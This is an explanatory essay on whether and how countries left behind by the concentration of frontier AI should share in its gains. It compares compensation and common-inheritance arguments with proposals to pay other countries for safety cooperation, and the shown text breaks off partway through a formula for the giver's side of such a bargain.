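# Compensating Countries That Lose Out as Frontier AI Concentrates

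## What frontier AI concentration is and what could be shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China. People in most other countries can use at least some of these systems, but their governments have little influence over how the companies build them, what they charge or whom they cut off. Most of the profits may well stay in the countries where the companies are based.

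Researchers, companies, United Nations bodies and some governments have proposed ways to share the gains from frontier AI more widely. Under some proposals, companies would pledge part of any very large profits, or governments would pay into an international fund. Others would guarantee countries the use of models or chips. The proposals differ in what would be shared and why, and some of these differences depend on how AI systems are made.

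### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips process text and other data and adjust the parameters step by step. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes leading models trained on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) for more than 100 days. Running the trained model is called inference. Each time someone sends a request, chips combine it with the finished parameters to compute an answer.

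Training a model and running it both need compute, the specialised chips and data centres of the AI industry. A developer pays for training once per model, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. The compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. Using more compute when a model runs also improves its results in mathematics and reasoning, as Dennis and colleagues note, so a country short of chips may get worse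 answers as well as fewer of them.

A country with no prospect of training a frontier model could still run one, or pay to use one over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, so users pay to run the model but not to train it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the parameters and sell access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the developer's machines. This was the most common arrangement among the notable models of 2025 (45 of 95, by Stanford HAI's count), and it lets the developer change the price or end the service.

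### Who has the chips, the models and the money

Chips, models and money are concentrated in partly different places, so no single figure measures the concentration. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to follow AI chips to the country where they end up. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models from a hand-picked list that includes influential work as well as record-setting systems, and not all of them are frontier AI. For *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counted companies worth more than $500 million that produce AI rather than merely use it, from chip designers to application makers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added up venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies.

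| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% in all | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| AI producers worth over $500 million | nearly 700 | about 250 | euro area 59, Israel 42, UK 40 | Rishabh and Shreeti |
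| Venture capital for AI firms, 2025 | about 75% | 5% | EU 6%, UK 5% | OECD |

China is much closer to the United States in model performance than in anything else in the table. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A country that needs a capable model could therefore turn to either the United States or China, while a plan to share profits would for now depend mostly on American companies.

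A chip can also be in one country and belong to a company from another. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American share by location is almost the same, but a data centre that Microsoft owns in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. In a dispute, the Malaysian government could send inspectors to the building, and the American government could give orders to the company.

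For most of the world, either share is close to zero. Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, part of an Oxford team, mapped the data centres of nine leading cloud companies. They found that more than 150 countries have virtually no compute fit for training modern models, and that Africa and South America are almost entirely left out, The Decoder reported.

A few places outside the two frontier states (the countries that host companies building frontier AI) also do very well. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Taiwan's AI firms are together worth more than twice its yearly economic output. AI firms in the United States are worth about one year's output, and those in South Korea about half a year's. According to *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), the world's 20 most valuable AI firms all come from the United States,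 China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The top seven, all American, are worth more than twice the other 13 combined.

These valuations cover whole companies, including Apple's phones and Amazon's shops, and they reflect profits that investors expect, which nobody can yet hand out. They also change quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, put OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion. Hardware is changing nearly as fast. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace holds, most of the computing power in use two years from now will come from chips that haven't been made yet, so today's shares of computing power could change.

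### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate" access across borders to AI's economic and wider social benefits. The word "efforts" excludes ordinary trade, such as a company selling chatbot subscriptions in Kenya at its usual price, even if Kenyans gain a good deal from it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, a "fair distribution" of AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities is one of its three pillars. The first definition is more useful for comparing rival views, because people can accept it whether or not they believe anything is owed.

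Dennis and colleagues then divide benefit sharing by what changes hands.

**Resources** are the inputs to AI: chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for example, buy compute together and let researchers from poorer countries use it, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Recipients could then build systems for their own languages, crops or diseases. These inputs depend on one another, however, so chips are of little use in a country without engineers to run them.

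**Access** means the use of finished systems. A company could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Access spares the recipient the cost of development, but the supplier can usually withdraw it. An access guarantee is meant to reduce that risk. It is a commitment that a country can use specified systems or compute on stated terms, with limits on cutting it off. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 group of rich democracies to make such guarantees enforceable and to have them cover compute and data as well as models.

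A frontier state could share **money** by taxing AI profits and spending the revenue on a larger foreign aid budget. Companies could also pay directly, as under the Windfall Clause, a binding promise made in advance to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits. Recipients could spend the money on AI or on something they need more. That choice may matter a lot where people cannot use AI. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023.

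### Four reasons to pay

Dennis and colleagues group the motives for benefit sharing into three categories: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of powerful states. They call the first two altruistic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes between a moral argument, that everyone should benefit from so powerful a technology, and an exchange. Its example of an exchange is the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of plants, microbes and other genetic resources share the gains with the countries that supply them.

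A transfer can be compensation for a loss, a share in something jointly produced, aid to the poor, or payment in a bargain. Public debate often treats these as the same, though each leads to a different payer, recipient and amount.

Talava is an imaginary country, and its figures are invented. It has 20 million people, 3 million of them very poor. Office work for foreign firms brought in $2 billion a year until those firms moved much of it to AI systems, and the income fell to $1.2 billion. Elsewhere in the economy, AI tools add $300 million a year. A foreign developer trained a speech model on the national broadcaster's archive and takes in $50 million a year from the model. Smugglers move AI chips through Talava's main port, and a frontier state would like Talava's government to inspect the cargo.

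Compensation is owed because the recipient is worse off than it would otherwise have been. If Talava had lost nothing, it would have no claim, however rich the AI companies became. The size of the claim depends on what would have happened without AI. If office income would have held steady, the loss is $800 million a year. If it would have dropped by $200 million anyway, AI accounts for $600 million. One might also subtract the $300 million gain, but only if the claimant is the country as a whole, because that money goes to different people from those who lost their jobs. Depending on these choices, the compensation owed is between $300 million and $800 million a year. The companies whose systems replaced the work would pay it, or perhaps their home governments would. The money should reach former office workers, who may well be better off than the average Talavan.

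A party can claim a share in a joint product without having lost anything. Talava's broadcaster can claim part of the proceeds because it supplied something of value. Dennis and colleagues describe one mechanism for this, a data trust, which licenses data to developers and receives a percentage of their revenue. At 10%, the developer of the speech model would owe $5 million a year. No other AI company would owe anything, and the office workers would get none of the money. The payment would grow with the product's sales and stop if the product failed.

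Need is the reason for giving aid. If $200 a year would make a real difference to each of the 3 million poorest Talavans, the amount is $600 million a year. Anyone able to give is a suitable payer, and AI profits are just one possible source of the money. The case for aid would be just as strong if drought had caused the poverty.

In a bargain, whoever wants something pays for it. The frontier state wants inspections at the port, a form of safety cooperation (acts by states that reduce the shared risks of AI). If inspections cost Talava $40 million a year and are worth $250 million to the frontier state, any price in between leaves both better off, and the exact price depends on how badly each side needs the deal. The money goes to the government that controls the port and stops when the inspections stop. A poorer, landlocked neighbour would get no offer because it has no port to inspect.

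One payment can serve more than one of these purposes, which is partly why people confuse them. A donor might send Talava $600 million for its poorest citizens and call it compensation, although none of it reaches the office workers. The purpose also affects the terms, since a buyer can make payment depend on what the other side does, but someone settling a debt normally has no right to do that.

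### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether sharing the gains from frontier AI requires any special effort. Prices for a given level of AI capability have been falling, and people in most countries can already use some version of the leading systems. It remains unclear whether ordinary markets will spread the gains to the rest of the world soon enough and, if some countries do lose, which ones, how much, and compared with what.

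Another question is whether frontier states and their companies owe other countries compensation for displacing those countries' workers or training on their data, or whether a transfer is a gift or a purchase. It is also unsettled whether the payers should divide the money equally between states, by population, or by need.

People who agree that something should be shared still disagree about what. They disagree about whether reliable access to other countries' systems is enough or a country needs compute of its own. They also disagree about whether a supplier could use a country's dependence to pressure it, and whether a written guarantee would survive a shortage or a war. If the thing shared is money, the question is whether companies and legislatures would keep a promise to pay once the sums became large.

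People also disagree about how sharing would affect safety. It could make governments more willing to enforce standards, admit inspectors and stop chip smuggling, or it could mainly put dangerous capabilities into more hands.

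## The view that other countries are owed a share

People who think that frontier states or their companies owe the rest of the world a share of AI's gains usually give one of two reasons. The first is that AI deprives people in other countries of their livelihoods, and those who profit should compensate them. The second is that AI companies built their systems from knowledge that all of humanity produced, so everyone has a claim on the return.

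The two claims often appear together. *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, describes AI as both "a product of humanity" and the result of companies looting humanity's creative work, and calls a tax on those companies "a reasonable compensatory measure". But either claim could be true without the other.

### Compensation for harm

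The compensation argument has three premises:

1. AI systems built in frontier states leave identifiable people in other countries worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Those people should not have to bear that loss so that others can gain.
3. The people who gain are the right ones to make good the loss, and they can do so and still come out ahead.

If all three hold, the gainers owe the losers a payment. The argument is appealing because someone can accept it without believing in equality between countries, or even in generosity. Most people already think that whoever profits by damaging others should pay for the damage.

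Whether a country is "worse off" depends on what its situation is compared with. In *Fairness in Practice*, a book on the ethics of trade, the philosopher Aaron James (2012) argues that trading countries should compensate people harmed by trade and divide the gains equally, unless developing countries get more. He tests for harm by comparing a person's prospects with what they would have been if the country had closed itself to trade around the time that person was born.

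James's test gives an odd result in Talava, the imaginary country that lost much of its office work for foreign firms to AI. Talavans would never have had foreign clients in a closed economy, so by this test losing them harmed nobody. Christian Barry (2014) makes this objection in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, using the example of a Mexican corn farmer who lived decently before NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and now struggles to make ends meet. The farmer would have been poorer still if Mexico had closed its economy when he was born, so by James's test NAFTA did not harm him. He could still claim a fair share of the gains from trade, but that share might not cover what he lost.

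Barry also doubts that anyone could carry out the comparison. A closed Mexico might have had any of several governments, and the United States might have treated Mexican migrants quite differently. He knows of no social scientist who thinks such an assessment is feasible. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, likewise doubt that a closed economy can serve as the benchmark.

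The same problem arises in a wider debate on global poverty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) surveys. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor by imposing global rules that keep them poor, such as the rule that lets any dictator who seizes a country sell its oil. Mathias Risse replies that most people in history were extremely poor, so dealings with rich countries have probably left poor people with higher incomes than they would have had without any contact. Alan Patten objects that Pogge compares what the poor have with what they would have under ideal justice, and that failing to bring about justice is different from causing poverty. Pogge answers that he is comparing the current rules with a feasible alternative that would produce far less deprivation.

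For AI, the feasible alternative might be the same technology plus a levy for displaced workers. Talava's office workers are certainly worse off than they would be with the levy. But if that counts as harm, the harm consists of not paying them, and calling this a harm assumes that they are owed the money, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

It is better to make a more modest comparison, with what these workers would have earned over the next few years if AI had not taken over their work. Barry thinks economists can make rough but fairly reliable estimates of this kind when they compare one policy with another, or with what came before. The estimate will be a range, and it will be more credible for one industry over five years than for a whole country over fifty. With that limit, the first premise can be true of some people, though economists would have to work out how many and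 where.

### Losing to a competitor

A country may have no claim to compensation even if its loss is well measured. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, treats lost sales and lost jobs as costs of taking part in a competitive economy. Workers and firms were not entitled to keep their customers, so a customer who leaves has taken nothing from them. Talava's office firms presumably won their contracts by charging less than clerks in richer countries, and Talava did not compensate those clerks.

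James answers that people who would gain from free trade can reasonably complain about forgoing it if nobody would lose from it, but cannot insist on it at the losers' expense. This position is reasonable, but applied consistently it covers the clerks as well as the Talavans, and everyone whose job goes to a cheaper factory abroad. It therefore supports insurance against economic change in general, with AI as one cause of loss among many.

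One feature of AI that might take it outside ordinary competition is that displaced workers may have helped to train their replacement. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes an internal memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and became public through a lawsuit. According to the memo, large companies were training models on widely distributed human labour while "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". The memo proposed paying the people who produced the data a fraction of the profits. An illustrator whose pictures trained an image generator has a better complaint than someone who simply lost to a cheaper rival. But this argument covers only people whose work went into the system, and many of those who lose their jobs will have contributed nothing that anyone could identify.

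The other feature is risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, mention that developers of advanced technology expose people worldwide to danger and may owe them something for it. A Talavan farmer who neither uses AI nor competes with it could still suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid. The farmer took no part in the market that created the danger, so the reply about fair competition does not apply. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not develop the point, and putting a price on such a risk would be very hard. Nearly everyone bears some of it, including Americans, so payments for it would resemble a universal dividend more than damages.

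### Who would be liable

Suppose the office workers do have a claim. An American company built the model, a Taiwanese company made the chips, and a German insurer used the system to replace its Talavan contractors and then cut its premiums. All three companies gained, and so did the insurer's customers. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share AI wealth, Anna Yelizarova expects the value to spread along the whole chain. She considers, as one option, requiring large companies that automate away much of their workforce to pay into a global fund as a condition of using advanced AI. The money would then come from companies that chose to replace their workers. She admits that this would require AI companies to coordinate and their customers to comply.

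The workers' own government may also be liable. James wants trading nations to protect their people with temporary trade barriers, direct compensation or social insurance. Barry thinks the corn farmer has a good complaint against Mexico, because it chose to open its market. Talava's government also chose an economy built on foreign contracts. But it has less tax revenue just when workers make their claims, so a rule that they must claim from their own government first could leave them with nothing.

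Governments are wary of liability. In climate talks, rich countries have agreed to help pay for damage but refused to accept that they are liable for it. The argument for compensation is most convincing for people who have suffered a recent, measurable loss and whose own work helped build the system that replaced them, and much less convincing as a claim by whole countries on AI profits in general.

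### Common inheritance

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh reach a much broader conclusion: everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments, from human rights, doing good at modest cost, the luck of birth, shared knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. The argument from shared knowledge can be set out like this:

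1. Frontier AI depends on knowledge that people all over the world built up over many generations and still maintain.
2. AI companies use that knowledge deliberately and for profit.
3. Those who profit from a joint undertaking owe a fair return to the others who sustain it.
4. Nearly everyone sustains this one, directly or indirectly.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. AI companies rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and other people's writing on the internet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that the AI industry could not exist without miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers. They accept that wages and taxes already repay some of these contributions, but doubt that the repayment is fair.

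The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would reject the third premise. He argued that people who merely receive a benefit that nobody can withhold from them do not normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that an AI company does much more than receive a benefit, because it gathers public knowledge on an industrial scale and sells what it makes from it. That seems right, but Nozick's main concern was forced payment, and they concede that a company could have a duty of fairness that others have no right to enforce. The argument therefore gives a company a good reason to make a pledge, but does not by itself justify a compulsory tax.

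The fourth premise has to cover fishers, small children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. This is an argument from ignorance, but a respectable one, since tax offices also use flat rates where exact ones would cost too much to work out. It makes a universal payment reasonable without showing that people on remote islands contributed. They add that the case would be fully universal if humanity also owned the earth's natural resources in common, but that would be a claim on minerals and energy, regardless of whose knowledge went into the models.

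Another version of the argument avoids counting contributions. Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, points out that one person's data are worth almost nothing until they are combined with the data of millions, and that people who sell theirs typically earn $5 to $15 a month. He therefore treats the material on the internet as a commons, like shared grazing land, which AI companies have fenced off. In the 1790s Thomas Paine argued that everyone should receive a sum of money at 21 because private owners had taken land that once belonged to all. Furendal argues that AI companies owe something similar to everyone, including people who never wrote anything online.

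Furendal himself raises the obvious objection that copying a website, unlike fencing off land, does not keep others out. An AI company might be more like the owner of a hydroelectric plant, who takes power from a river and lets the water flow on. He replies that the companies collected the material when it was unusually cheap and plentiful. AI-generated text is now filling the web and undermining the news organisations that paid people to write well, so those who come later will find a poorer commons. This may be true, but it turns the argument back into one about harm. It would require an estimate of how good the web would otherwise have been, and the main losers would be publishers and later developers. The version based on fair return is stronger because it does not require anyone to have lost anything.

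### Why AI, and how much

If shared knowledge gives everyone a claim on AI, it should also give them one on the steam engine and the semiconductor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this. They begin with obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations while women died in childbirth. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply their claim to any technology that transforms many areas of life and could do enormous good. Under that rule, the makers of an ordinary stapler owe nothing, although they also relied on inherited knowledge. The rule distinguishes AI from staplers by the size of the stakes, so it depends on need and the good that sharing could do.

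AI uses earlier people's work more directly than most inventions do. A drug company relies on what earlier chemists discovered, whereas an AI company trains a system on texts that people wrote and sells that system, which can restate much of what the texts contain. But this difference supports a claim by the people who wrote the texts, and many of the world's poorest people wrote none of them.

Common ownership of knowledge may also require less than a payment. In *Is There a Human Right to Essential Pharmaceuticals?*, Risse argues that humanity has a shared claim to ideas, much like its claim to the earth. He concludes that excessive patent rights must not keep people from medicines, but he does not extend this to a right to be supplied with medicines that are not yet available. By the same reasoning, an AI company might meet its obligation by publishing its research or releasing open-weight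 models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think publication is sometimes too dangerous and often not enough. They accept that ordinary sales could meet the obligation if the price does not keep many people from using the product, but they doubt that markets alone will achieve this for AI. Someone could therefore accept the inheritance argument and still think that cheap, widely available chatbots are most of what the companies owe.

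The argument also does not establish how large a share other countries are owed. AI would not exist without both the shared knowledge and the companies' engineers and money, and no formula divides the credit between two contributions that were both necessary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say only that everyone should get "something significant", that some people may deserve more than others, and that nobody has a right to keep all the benefit.

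How much each person would receive depends heavily on the rate and on how the money is divided. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit, 1% of it would come to about $1.20 for each person alive, and 10% to about $12. If the 10% went only to the tenth of humanity who live on less than $3 a day, each would receive about $120, more than a tenth of what any of them lives on in a year.

### Whether the duty stops at the border

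Many people who argue that AI draws on a common inheritance would pay only their fellow citizens. US Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writes that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". His bill of June 2026 would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. The fund's annual payments would go to Americans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. It is unsurprising that a senator would favor American voters, but excluding Kenyans and Peruvians needs a justification if they also helped to build AI.

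Some philosophers hold that a country owes less to other countries than to its own people. John Rawls, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as the start of the modern debate, thought inequality within a country was just only if it helped the worst off. Between countries, he recognised a duty to help societies that lacked the means to govern themselves decently, but only until they could. Michael Blake attributes the difference to coercion. A state forces its laws of property and tax on its own people, so it must justify the resulting distribution to them. Thomas Nagel goes further, arguing that justice applies only within a state and that duties beyond it are only humanitarian, such as preventing starvation.

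Simon Caney asks readers to imagine two people with the same abilities and needs, one in a rich society and one in a poor society that has never had contact with it. He cannot see what entitles the luckier one to more. In *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, a reply to Blake, he argues that egalitarian principles apply worldwide. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel instead challenge Blake's premise, arguing that global rules are coercive too because countries cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization.

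Most of this dispute is about equality, which neither argument for sharing AI's gains depends on. A factory that poisons a river owes something to the farmers downstream even if they live in another country, and little in Rawls or Blake suggests otherwise. The compensation argument therefore applies fairly well across borders.

The common inheritance argument is more open to objection because it requires people all over the world to belong to one undertaking with duties of fair return. An early critic of global versions of Rawls's theory observed that people have traded pottery since prehistoric times without becoming a single cooperative enterprise. Scientists have more in common than potters and their customers, since they share a norm that those who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. It is harder to show that this norm gives a claim to someone in a fishing village who has never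 had anything to do with science.

### What people say when asked

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to ask 1,041 people in 64 countries why they thought AI's benefits should be shared. The Project's report, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, found that about 46% chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data that companies had used without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common reason in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where half the respondents chose it.

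The figures do not clearly support the Collective Intelligence Project's conclusion that people see the money as a return on a common inheritance and not as compensation for harm. Lost jobs and personal data, both claims about something that happened to particular people, together drew 45%, practically the same as shared knowledge.

Respondents were more decided about which regions a global fund should serve first, with 64% choosing the poorest, even if AI had not caused the poverty. Neither of the two arguments directly supports this priority, since the poorest regions may have lost little to AI and an inheritance would normally go to all the heirs. Many respondents seem to have thought that shared knowledge justified collecting the money, but that it should be spent according to need. Most (67%) also preferred cash sent directly to people, while only 9% preferred government grants or better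 public services.

The respondents were far from representative of the world's population. They were recruited through Prolific, an online survey service, and 67% were under 35. Most lived in urban areas, and 98% came across AI at least once a week. About two billion people could not take part because they have no internet access, and they probably include many of those whom respondents wanted to help first. The project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. The results are reasonable evidence that the idea of shared knowledge appeals to young internet users in many countries, but they cannot show how taxpayers in frontier states would vote on paying for it.

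### What each argument means for a scheme

A compensation scheme has to trace harm, and its payments should end when the loss ends. Someone must decide which Talavan office workers lost their jobs to AI, how much they would otherwise have earned and whose system replaced them.

An inheritance scheme can simply set a rate, collect it from every company above some size and pay everyone for as long as the profits last. Even equal payments would matter more in poor countries. The Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report* proposes a far larger fund, unrelated to AI and financed by taxes on the world's richest people, that would pay every country the same amount per inhabitant. Those payments would average about 9% of yearly economic output in sub-Saharan Africa and 2% to 3% in Europe and North America. Yelizarova would begin with the poorest communities and expand as the money grew.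 That is sensible while funds are short, but the inheritance argument requires the fund to expand, because one that paid only the poorest would be an aid programme.

Both arguments change the status of the people who receive the money. Furendal wants citizens to hold shares in AI companies through public funds and collect dividends as owners. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distrust even the word "sharing", because it can imply that the gains belong to the giver and leave the recipient dependent. If the money is a debt, a frontier state cannot withhold it until Talava agrees to inspect its port. This appeals much more to Talava than to the frontier state. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who want a fairer distribution, concede that global justice "barely influences decision-making".

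## The view that sharing is payment for safety cooperation

A frontier state that accepts no duty to share AI's gains may still share them in exchange for something it wants. Another country can enforce safety rules in its data centres, admit inspectors, stop chip smugglers or agree not to build certain systems. These acts protect people far beyond that country's borders, but the country bears most of the burden itself. People who take the strategic view think frontier states should give money, technology or access to AI in return.

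Supporters of this view start from a collective action problem. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen can release it anywhere, so all countries gain if all of them regulate. But a single country may do better by keeping its rules loose to attract investment while relying on everyone else's caution. Dennis and colleagues add that governments may refuse to sign safety agreements for fear of holding back their own young AI industries. If only members receive AI benefits, countries give up more by staying out.

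### What the proposals would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes a pact led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate frontier AI on their own territory to a common standard limited to catastrophic risks. They would also keep high-risk systems away from non-members, mainly through export controls and better security for model parameters. The members that gain most from AI would pay for benefits to the others, especially in poorer regions.

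Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning, partly because some developing countries feel that similar programmes for nuclear technology fell short. He describes the benefits as compensating members for the burden of regulation, which the pact itself creates. He also thinks using AI to enrich the whole world is a moral imperative, so the strategic and moral views are compatible.

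An international body would set the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance. A government that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of frontier chips and software.

That threat depends on how much control the members have over supply. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, but he concedes that the pact would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. The threat is already weak for software, because Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones and anyone can download some of the best.

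*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country might have to license large training runs, the companies behind them and large data centres. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme resembles aviation regulation, in which a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

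Poorer countries would get access to members' markets and help with the cost of qualifying. The new organisation would inspect companies for any government that lacked the staff, but that government would still have to impose the penalties. Frontier states would mostly supervise their own companies, so that inspectors could not carry trade secrets abroad. Trager and colleagues also want this organisation or another one to spread safe AI technology, but they say much less about how it would do this.

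In the strictest version, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each government prefers to leave it to the others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk exclusion itself. But if one large market left, others could follow in a chain, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar rule for hardware, under which countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

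Some evidence supports using trade in this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. But a trade treaty could succeed simply because its members want to trade, so the finding may not apply to a safety treaty with trade penalties.

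*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new supplier called the Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would work much like Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. It would buy access to AI systems from leading developers or build its own, then provide them to members along with training and infrastructure. Governments could earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or restricting its military use. A separate organisation would set the standards and perhaps check whether members met them.

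Ho and colleagues call this use of the Collaborative speculative and warn that the powerful systems that would attract the most members could also do the most damage if they spread. Offering only safe, narrow tools would avoid this risk, but few governments would change their military plans to get tools such as a crop-disease detector.

Some American policy advice already resembles such a bargain. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, recommends that the United States keep developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that prevent either country from overtaking it in compute. Both partners would therefore have to accept staying behind as part of the bargain. CNAS also suggests supporting access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute.

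### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Some advocates of strategic sharing distinguish between benefit sharing and power sharing. Benefit sharing, in this narrower sense, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Examples include foreign aid and monitored access to a model through an API. Power sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. For example, a frontier state might hand over the parameters of its best model, supply offensive weapons, or give another government a veto over which systems its companies train. The boundary is vague because a very large payment that the giver cannot take back also shifts power.

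Shared benefits may be enough to secure the cooperation of Talava, the imaginary country whose port smugglers use, because it has no frontier AI programme to give up. China has one, and would ask for much more before closing it. Such a programme yields useful products, but it also protects its owner against a rival that would otherwise be the only country with an overwhelming technology. Cheap access to American models could replace the products but not the protection, since the United States could end that access at any time and leave China with neither its own programme nor the American models. If relations were bad enough, China might even attack American data centres before the United States could become the only country with such a technology.

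China would still have its copy of the leading model after a quarrel. A veto over new training runs is less secure because the country with the computers could ignore it, though ignoring it would give some warning.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a radical form of power sharing, in which a single international laboratory would develop all the most advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs elsewhere that used more than about 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. They would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would stop exports of AI chips to countries that refused to join or broke the ban. In return, members would have a say in how the technology developed and a share of its benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical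 treatments.

But Hausenloy and colleagues also worry about theft and misuse, so they suggest that many countries join the ban and far fewer take part in the most sensitive research. A country outside the laboratory would give up its own programme in exchange for a vote and a promise. The paper does not address whether governments would accept this.

Sharing power can also increase the danger that the deal is meant to reduce. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study when two competing states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Giving it a frontier AI model might let it do so. A government that expects payment for stopping its programme also has a reason to expand it first.

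### When a country would accept

A country should join if what it expects to gain exceeds what it gives up:

(1 − *p*) × *B* + *R* > *C* + *V*

Here *B* is the value of the benefit and *p* is the chance that the giver withdraws it. *R* is the country's gain from lower risk, *C* is the cost of complying, and *V* is the value of the best rival offer minus the cost of any conditions attached to it. The formula assumes that the country cannot accept both offers.

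*R* should include only the reduction in risk caused by the country's own decision to join. If fifty other governments are already policing dangerous AI, Talava enjoys most of the protection whether it joins or not. *R* will therefore usually be small for a small country, which will have to be persuaded mainly by payment. O'Keefe's proposal mainly increases *B*, while the inspection service that Trager and colleagues describe reduces *C*. Their trade restrictions instead make it worse to stay outside.

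The giver has a matching condition:

(1 − *q*) × *S* + *M* > *K* + *D*

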